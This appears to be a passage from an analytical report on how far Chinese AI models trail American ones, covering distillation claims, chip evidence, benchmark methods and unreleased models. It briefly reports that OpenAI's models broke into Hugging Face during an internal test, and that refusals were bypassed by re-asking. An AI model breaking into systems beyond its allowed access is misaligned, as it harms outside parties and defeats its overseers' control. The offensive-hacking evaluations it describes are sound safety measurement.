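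Anthropic competes with these companies, argues in the same post for export controls on chips, and described its evidence without publishing the logs. Still, there is a strong case that the three companies collected Claude's outputs on a large scale, because the evidence is specific and companies that had seen the same activity on their own platforms corroborated some of it. It is much less clear how much their models improved as a result. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.05% of what Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. Distillation on this scale could not replace pretraining, but it could matter a lot in the later stages, which need far less data. For V3, the stages after pretraining and the extension to longer texts took 0.2% of the chip time.

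The accusation against Kimi K3 itself had less support. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports his claim that Moonshot ran an internal platform for distillation and kept switching its means of access to avoid detection. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, notes that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to build Kimi K3. AI researchers disagreed over whether the two models' release dates made distillation possible.

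Kimi K3's abilities offer indirect clues about how it was built. In tests by CAISI and UK AISI, it was much weaker at hacking than the leading American models but came close to them on general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would get plenty of ordinary programming and very little hacking. The two institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured hacking skills that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

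The explanation is reasonable, but the same result would follow if Moonshot had put little effort into hacking. An analyst could try to tell the two explanations apart by looking at other subjects. If Moonshot distilled Claude heavily, Kimi K3 should also be unusually weak in other areas that Anthropic blocks, such as dangerous biology, but not in specialised areas that Anthropic leaves open.

Some evidence suggests that Moonshot did more than distill Claude. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3*, Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that distillation alone could not explain Kimi K3's results. On Moonshot's model card, Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on several tests, including one of finding information on the web (91.2 to 88.0). A model that only imitated Claude would be unlikely to do that, though Moonshot could have trained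 it on the outputs of several models. The architecture is stronger evidence, because a model's answers do not reveal how its layers work. Moonshot therefore could not have got Kimi Delta Attention by questioning Claude.

Moonshot therefore has real engineering ability of its own, and has very probably also trained on the outputs of American models. Only Moonshot could measure how much those outputs contributed, because that would require training Kimi K3 again without them, and it has no reason to do so.

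### Chips as evidence

A Chinese model can also depend on foreign hardware. The weights contain no record of the chips that produced them, but a model's design sometimes gives hints. DeepSeek's H800s sit in groups of eight, and data moves about three times as fast within a group as between groups. DeepSeek therefore built V3 so that each token uses experts from at most four groups, and the published model still follows this rule. The technical report also describes how the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when adding up eight-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one of DeepSeek's tests. Anyone who owns an H800 can check this precision limit. These details make it very likely that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s or a close relative, though they don't rule out other chips as well.

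Moonshot has been less open about Kimi K3. Its launch post does not name the training chips. It does mention that Moonshot ran some benchmarks of the finished model on the H20, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and had the model write fast routines for chips from Nvidia and another vendor. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, adds that Moonshot tested the finished model on Nvidia's H200.

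Stan (2026), in *White House*, quotes Kratsios as saying that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms. The word "likely" suggests that Kratsios knew, or thought he knew, where the chips were and inferred what Moonshot did with them. By 28 July neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the allegation, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

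The published files cannot show whether the allegation is true. Kimi K3 uses a four-bit number format from a family that Blackwell chips handle directly, which is consistent with the allegation. But Moonshot says it chose the format so that the model would run on a broad range of hardware, and it would want the model to run well on customers' Blackwell chips whichever chips it had used for training.

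Moonshot might not have needed to own such chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out when Kimi K3 came out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. The compute estimate for a Chinese model therefore shows how much computing a company got access to, which may be much more than China could supply by itself. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* made a similar point in early 2025 about the popular comparison between R1 and Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek and other Chinese developers still relied on American-made hardware. A rival studying V3 or Kimi K3 can learn how good Chinese engineers are, but it learns very little about Chinese chips.

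### Serving capacity

Serving a model to millions of people is a different task from training it, and a rival can learn from the weights only how much computation each user would need. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, compared with six in training. If Moonshot pretrained Kimi K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, then serving 46 trillion tokens would take as much computation as pretraining did. A service that handled half a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in about three months, and would need more computation for as long as it ran. Kimi K3 is also awkward to run, as Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 chips for it.

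Taboga reports that soon after the launch, demand exceeded what Moonshot could serve, and the company temporarily stopped taking new subscribers. Kimi K3 was also the slowest of the six models he compared, at 32.9 tokens per second against 73.4 for Claude Fable 5. After R1, CSIS had predicted that American chip restrictions would hold Chinese companies back more in running models than in training them. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, made the same distinction about Kimi K3. She thinks a small laboratory with good judgment can reduce the compute needed to make a frontier model, even if it cannot afford to serve one.

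The pause is better evidence about Moonshot than about China. Moonshot has roughly 300 employees, and any start-up might run short of chips after a sudden success. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba have far more infrastructure, and once the weights were public, other companies could run Kimi K3 on their own chips. To estimate how much AI China as a whole could serve, a rival would have to count China's chips and data centres, including those Chinese companies rent abroad.

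## How evaluators estimate how far one country is behind another

To estimate a capability lag, an evaluator tests a new Chinese model, combines the results into a score, and looks up when an American model first scored as high. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own test results, analyzed the same way, imply a lag of about two months. Most of the difference comes from which tests each chose.

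### Testing the model

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI first downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, then ran them on cloud servers it controlled. It sent nothing to the Chinese companies' services.

CAISI checks its set-up by reproducing scores that the developer has published. For DeepSeek V4 it used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for GLM-5.2 it added a mathematics competition. This check would catch a faulty copy of the model or a wrong setting. It is less useful for tests in which the model works as an agent, because more can go wrong when a model runs commands and uses tools for a long time.

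CAISI (2026) then ran DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI describes two of the nine as held-out, meaning their questions are not public and developers should not have been able to train on them. These are PortBench, which CAISI wrote, and a set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that its makers call "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen them. The table compares DeepSeek V4 with two American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April.

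| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held-out) | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Answer expert-level science questions | 79% | 72% | 74% |
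| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Solve competition mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges. It leads on four of the other six benchmarks and is at most five points behind on the remaining two. Someone who saw only those six would conclude that DeepSeek had nearly caught up.

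### Turning results into one score

To combine the results, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability, θ, and every task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% if it is two units above, and falls to 27% if it is one unit below. Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so evaluators use a computer to search for the values that best fit the record of successes and failures. For the DeepSeek V4 evaluation, that record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones.

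The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap, because the fit accounts for differences in difficulty. It can also fill in missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on only part of the hacking benchmark and estimated the 32% from that part.

The formula gives each model a single ability score, which assumes that a model better at one thing is better at everything. DeepSeek V4 fits this assumption poorly because its results are uneven, so its overall score depends heavily on how much weight each test gets. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one current benchmark each, while mathematics had three. The three benchmarks on which DeepSeek V4 did badly therefore carried roughly half the total weight. An evaluator who cared mostly about science and mathematics could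 report a much shorter lag from the same results.

### From a score to months

CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so the ratio of their odds is

10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

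Suppose GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. DeepSeek V4's odds are 14 times lower, or about 0.28 to 1, so it solves the task 22% of the time. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, DeepSeek V4 solves it about 88% of the time. The same difference in ability therefore looks much larger on hard tasks than on easy ones. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the ratio of their odds between about 11 and 18.

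CAISI then plots the best American models by release date and finds when they reached the Chinese model's level. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in August 2025. In the six months after GPT-5, the best American scores rose by about 33 points a month. At that rate, a 28-point error in DeepSeek V4's score would change the lag by less than a month, so statistical noise cannot explain the difference between eight months and two.

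CAISI based the two-month figure on the scores in DeepSeek's technical report. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out roughly two months earlier.

A rival can use either figure to estimate how long ago American models were at DeepSeek V4's level, but not to predict how long China will take to reach GPT-5.5's level.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

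Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. At hacking, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8 for coding. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

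UK AISI and CAISI published a government assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, before the weights came out, but it covers only hacking and gives no lag in months. They used ExploitBench, which presents a model with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 got 32% of the available credit, and GLM-5.2 got 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target's machine. The leading models in the comparison reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

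The institutes also let Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable publicly released models completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

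The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is much less certain than those for other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot's weak result also did not mean that China was equally weak. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, found that it could build complete attacks on its own. They compared this ability with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and shared only with selected partners. If the comparison is fair, China had a model with this ability about four months after Anthropic announced one, and weeks after Kimi K3 failed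 at all 41 full exploits. To estimate a country's lag in hacking, an evaluator has to test its best hacking model, which may not be its best or most famous model overall.

### Estimates from other evaluators

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both lagged further on The Last Ones, a simulated network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models when released. UK AISI treats its simulated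 networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them than short tasks.

Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds when a closed model first scored as high. The average gap was four months, or eight points on the index, which Epoch AI compares with the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The scores have wide margins of error. Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model from April, scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3 that includes both GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-5.5 at 158.2. Much of this uncertainty is probably common to all the models, because nearly all the intervals are lopsided in the same way, so the order of the models is likely to be more reliable than the intervals suggest.

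Epoch AI also has an index for hacking alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on that index.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, measured how long open models took to match particular closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) uses different tests for each period, because any given test eventually stops distinguishing between models as developers master it. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

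Other estimates use indexes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports Intelligence Index scores of 52 for DeepSeek V4 and 60 for GPT-5.5. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* converts scores on this index into dates, and estimates that DeepSeek V4 is only 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 is 3.4 months behind.

The most recent figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses another Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparing models over time. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. The lag at release was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 days for DeepSeek R1.

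The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also gave an informal estimate for Kimi K3 in *On Kimi K3*, written before the weights came out. He put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. A preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. He noted that the Axios headline that China had erased America's lead rested on a single ranking, in which people vote on models' answers.

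| Source | Date | What is compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 with US models, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's own scores | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 with US models | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open model with closed models, daily average | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 with closed models | 2.2 and 3.4 months |
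| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 with closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mowshowitz | July 2026 | Kimi K3 with closed models | At least 4 months, perhaps 6 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | Kimi K2.6 with Opus 4.5; GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
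| Barry | 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Only CAISI's figures compare China with the United States directly. The others compare open models with closed ones, which gives nearly the same result as long as the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones American. Raschka found that the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, but that is a gap between American open and closed models, not between countries. None of the estimates include unreleased models from either country.

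### Why the estimates differ

Developers can raise their scores on a public benchmark without copying its questions. Much of a modern model's skill comes from practice in "environments", sets of tasks that a computer can mark. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a company can build environments closely resembling a public benchmark. It can also buy them. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments and data, and their followers, many of them Chinese, later buy the same material at a steep discount.

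Training a model on particular tasks does make it better at them, but a rival also needs to know whether the improvement carries over to other work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought Kimi K3 had some brittleness that suggested Moonshot had tuned it for benchmarks (*Import AI 465*). Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, which would mean no lag, yet they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

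Training on test material probably explains part of DeepSeek V4's poor showing on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but not all of it, because DeepSeek V4 also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. All three benchmarks were hard for Opus 4.6 too, which scored at most 63% on each, while every model in the table scored at least 92% on the mathematics tests. UK AISI also found longer lags on long attacks than on short tasks. So Chinese models may be further behind on hard, unfamiliar or lengthy work. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by writing new questions as difficult as those in a public benchmark. If DeepSeek V4 did much worse on the new questions and American models did not, training on the old ones would be the likely cause.

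The estimated lag can also depend on the choice of tests. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview when R1 was released, 130 days after the American model. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used, R1 scored 12 points lower than o1-preview, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release.

#### Limits and settings that hold a model back

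Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may use on a task. CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens on PortBench and the hacking challenges, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. A low limit can lower the score of a model that needs to reason at length, and Moonshot had reported all of Kimi K3's scores at maximum effort. Still, the limits may not change the estimated lag much. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens on its short tasks. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, it matched open models to the same closed models.

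Equal numbers of tokens can cost very different amounts. At the developers' advertised prices, UK AISI calculated that an attempt on The Last Ones using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. For $85, someone could make one attempt with Opus 4.5 or about 70 with DeepSeek V4, only one of which would need to succeed. A comparison at equal cost might give a considerably shorter lag, though extra attempts do not help if the model can never complete a necessary step.

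A model may also need particular instructions to do its best, and getting the best out of a model is called elicitation. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI tested it without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. UK AISI did not try to optimise its set-up for open models, and says it probably underestimates them slightly as a result. Refusals had little effect on the American models' scores, since some of their safeguards were off. DeepSeek V4 sometimes refused a task, but UK AISI usually got it to comply by asking again. These problems make open models look somewhat weaker than they are. They could plausibly add some weeks to the estimated lag, but probably not six months.

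#### When the clock starts and stops

The lag is smallest on the day a new model comes out, then grows by one day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI's daily average includes the days between releases, so it tends to be longer than a figure taken on release day.

Raschka counts from the release of the weights, but Moonshot had offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service since 23 October. The lag was 52 days if counted from that date. The earlier date is better for judging what China can do, because the model evidently existed by then.

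#### Months that contain more progress

Mowshowitz wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models had been, "but the months are denser now". American companies have been releasing better models more often. Cloutier and colleagues calculated that the leading laboratories had released a new model every 51 days on average since coding agents took off, compared with every 120 days before. A four-month lag therefore now means being more than two releases behind, rather than one.

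Judging by CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 and its competitors, China could halve its lag in months while its models fell further behind in capability. Opus 4.6 scored about 200 points higher than GPT-5 had six months earlier, a gain of about 33 points a month. GPT-5.5 came out eleven weeks after Opus 4.6 and scored another 261 points higher, a gain of roughly 100 points a month. A country eight months behind at the slower rate would trail by about 265 points, while a country four months behind at the faster rate would trail by about 400.

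These rates depend on only three models from two companies, and Epoch AI's index does not show the same acceleration. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag went from three months and about seven points to four months and eight points, which implies a slightly slower pace of progress, if anything. The evaluators also disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI found that it had narrowed in hacking, and Cloutier and colleagues found that catching up takes half as long in each new period. But Epoch AI's average lag grew by a month, and CAISI's chart shows the United States ahead by a fairly steady eight months.

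A rival should therefore ask for the difference in scores as well as the lag in months, and ideally for a list of tasks that one country's models can do and the other's cannot. For example, Kimi K3 completed none of the 41 exploits. That result is easier to interpret than a lag because a network defender can act on it without knowing how fast anyone is progressing.

### How far to trust CAISI

The longest lag in the table comes from CAISI, a US government body whose official task includes assessing "adversary" AI. It may have a motive to find the adversary behind, though it might equally want to exaggerate the threat. Only CAISI holds the PortBench tasks, so outsiders cannot check whether they are fair or whether CAISI marks them correctly. CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench when it published the DeepSeek V4 results, but others would need the tasks themselves to repeat the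 test. If CAISI published the tasks, developers could train on them.

CAISI answers that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. If so, it cannot have searched for the tests on which DeepSeek V4 did worst. But a set of tests can favour one side even if it was chosen before anyone saw the results, and readers cannot verify the commitment unless CAISI publishes the list beforehand.

The set of tests has also changed from one model to the next. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, two months later, add ExploitBench but do not include ARC-AGI-2 or any other test of abstract reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement, from eight months behind for DeepSeek V4 to six for GLM-5.2, may come from dropping a test on which DeepSeek V4 did badly.

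Held-out tests may also be less secret from American companies than from Chinese ones. CAISI runs the Chinese weights on servers it controls, but it reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so it has to send the questions outside those servers. If an American company kept the questions and trained on them, its later models would have an unfair advantage. Contracts can forbid this, but outsiders cannot check whether the companies comply.

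CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese models. It reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. Other evaluators reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2 with their own tests. UK AISI, which works closely with CAISI, found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, as CAISI did for hacking overall. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a private firm, used different benchmarks and found that it had caught up with GPT-5.2 after six months.

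The lag of about six months for GLM-5.2 is therefore fairly well supported. The eight months for DeepSeek V4 is less well supported, because it depends heavily on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Given UK AISI's results on hacking, five to eight months is a safer estimate. DeepSeek's two-month figure is too short for any purpose involving hard or unfamiliar tasks. The 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro may be too short for the same reason, since an index from the same testing firm put DeepSeek V4 only 2.2 months behind.

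## Stronger models that stay unreleased

Nearly all estimates of China's lag compare models that the public can use. But laboratories usually have a model for weeks or months before releasing it, and some models are never released. The estimates therefore understate China's lag if American laboratories wait longer than Chinese ones, and overstate it if Chinese laboratories wait longer, in which case China could even be ahead.

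### From the observed lag to the true lag

Suppose an American laboratory first reaches some level of capability on date A, and a Chinese laboratory first reaches it on date B. Each then waits for its own holding time before releasing a model at that level. An evaluator who sees only the releases measures

observed lag = (B + Chinese holding time) − (A + US holding time)

The true lag is B − A, so

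true lag = observed lag + US holding time − Chinese holding time

The numbers in this table are illustrative, and all are in months.

| Observed lag | US holding time | Chinese holding time | True lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | −2 (China is ahead) |

Equal holding times cancel out, so anyone who treats the observed lag as the true one is assuming that both countries wait equally long.

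A change in how long laboratories hold their models before release can also look like a change in the gap between countries. Suppose China is actually seven months behind and both countries hold their models for one month. Evaluators will correctly measure a seven-month lag. If American laboratories then start holding their models for four months, the observed lag falls to four months, although China has not caught up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) thought this was the most likely explanation for Kimi K3's apparent success, and argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because they were unsure what the law would let them release.

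The holding times in the formula must be those for the level being compared, which may be fairly old. DeepSeek V4 matched GPT-5, so its true lag depends on how long OpenAI had a model that good before August 2025, not on what OpenAI had left unreleased when V4 came out. Similarly, scaling01 found that Claude Mythos Preview did not affect Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, because Kimi K3 only matched older American models.

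Today's unreleased models matter more for predicting how long China will take to match the best current American model. On scaling01's trend line, a released Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic's staff had an early version six weeks before the announcement, so the actual lag could be more than 12 months, less however long the Chinese company holds its own model before releasing it.

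### How long American laboratories wait

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could use a first version from 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not make it generally available, mainly because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Only selected partners that maintain important software got access, and only for security work. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public got its first model of this class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months after the first internal use. The February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, in which case Anthropic withheld the full capability for somewhat less time.

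Hacking ability was withheld from the public for longer. When a user asks Fable 5 for help with hacking, or with most topics in biology and chemistry, an older model answers instead. In Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, these safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. Selected partners could use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. A foreign government with only a customer's access would therefore underestimate American hacking ability more than American programming ability.

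Z.ai's GLM-5.3 lags Mythos Preview on hacking by about five and a half months, rather than four, if the lag is counted from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview. That figure should be reduced by the time Z.ai had GLM-5.3 before announcing it, which is unknown.

OpenAI's holding times are less certain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives about six months for GPT-4, and weeks or months for leading models in general. OpenAI disclosed its Astra model on 1 August 2026 (Willison, 2026), when it published ten results in mathematics and computer science from an internal version. It released GPT-6 Astra in the week of 8 September (Axios, *AI is changing math*, 2026). The gap is five weeks, but OpenAI must have held the model for longer, because it needed some time before August to get the results.

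| Capability | The laboratory had it by | The public could use it | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | March 2023 | About 6 months |
| Mythos-class models, except hacking and biology | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | About 3.5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026 | Early September 2026 | At least 5 weeks |
| OpenAI's October mathematics model | September 2026 | Not by 7 October 2026 | Unknown |

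OpenAI has also had models that it never meant to release. On 21 July 2026, five days after Kimi K3's launch, it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during what should have been an internal test. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model* reports that one of them was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was then selling, and that OpenAI later called it a research prototype. So scaling01 was right that OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model while people were comparing its public models with Kimi K3. The holding time for such a prototype's capability ends when the public gets access to any equally capable model.

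The last row of the table refers to the model that produced the 722 mathematics manuscripts OpenAI published on 6 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that in September the same model had produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Anthropic had an unreleased research version of Claude around the same time, according to Axios.

Outsiders can learn about an unreleased model from its published proofs. Anyone with the right training can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, and a computer can check many of OpenAI's. The proofs therefore set a lower bound on the model's ability, though only in mathematics. Observers also need to know how often the model failed. In August, Willison complained that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried. In October, OpenAI disclosed that the model had attempted about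 4,000 problems and that its results fell into 372 groups, which suggests a success rate of very roughly one in eleven. A week before that disclosure, a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had asked laboratories to stop testing hard problems on private models, because this could leave other mathematicians behind. If the laboratories agreed, foreign governments would lose one of their few ways to assess unreleased American models.

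Developers may start holding models for longer before releasing them. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, argue that once a model can do a researcher's work, its developer has a strong reason to use it privately, because selling it would speed up competitors' research too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about what laboratories would do with such models. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. The interviewees also mentioned pressures against keeping models internal, such as the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

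Two to four months seems a reasonable guess for how long a major American model stays unreleased in 2026. Most cases with known dates are famous models, and routine upgrades may come out faster.

### Whether Chinese laboratories hide stronger models

Fewer dates are available for Chinese models. DeepSeek had a model from the R1 series at least a month before it published R1. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing it, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro within two weeks of offering them as services. These intervals are all minimums, since each company had its model before outsiders heard of it.

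Chinese companies have good commercial reasons not to hold back their best models much longer. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reports that Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of over $20 billion, roughly a hundred times its annual revenue. It was also reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, as Z.ai and MiniMax had done in January. Investors at that valuation are paying for the technology they expect, so a company that hid its best model would lose its main selling point. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* argues that neither the governments nor the companies in either country have an incentive to disclose their progress. That may be true of the governments, but Moonshot's need to attract investors seems to give it such an incentive.

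*Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes China's approach as open development and rapid deployment, although some laboratories are exceptions. Chinese companies may also spend less time on safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could add a month to the true gap.

DeepSeek has admitted that it lacks the chips to serve V4 Pro, the larger version of V4, to most customers, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). A company in that position can't easily spare thousands of chips to train a much better model in secret. A shortage might also delay a release, but it would delay an open-weight model less because other companies can host it.

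The argument that China lacks the chips and data to develop a competitive frontier model has limits. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, made that argument in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), about three weeks before Kimi K3 came out.

For the companies that publish, a holding time of one or two months fits the evidence best. If American companies hold their models for two to four months, the true lag would usually be somewhat longer than the observed one. Epoch AI found that released Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If holding times stayed about the same over that period, the true average would be eight or nine months.

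#### The case for a hidden Chinese lead

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China quite possibly had very good private models, and that Americans would be arrogant to assume otherwise. He did not point to any particular model.

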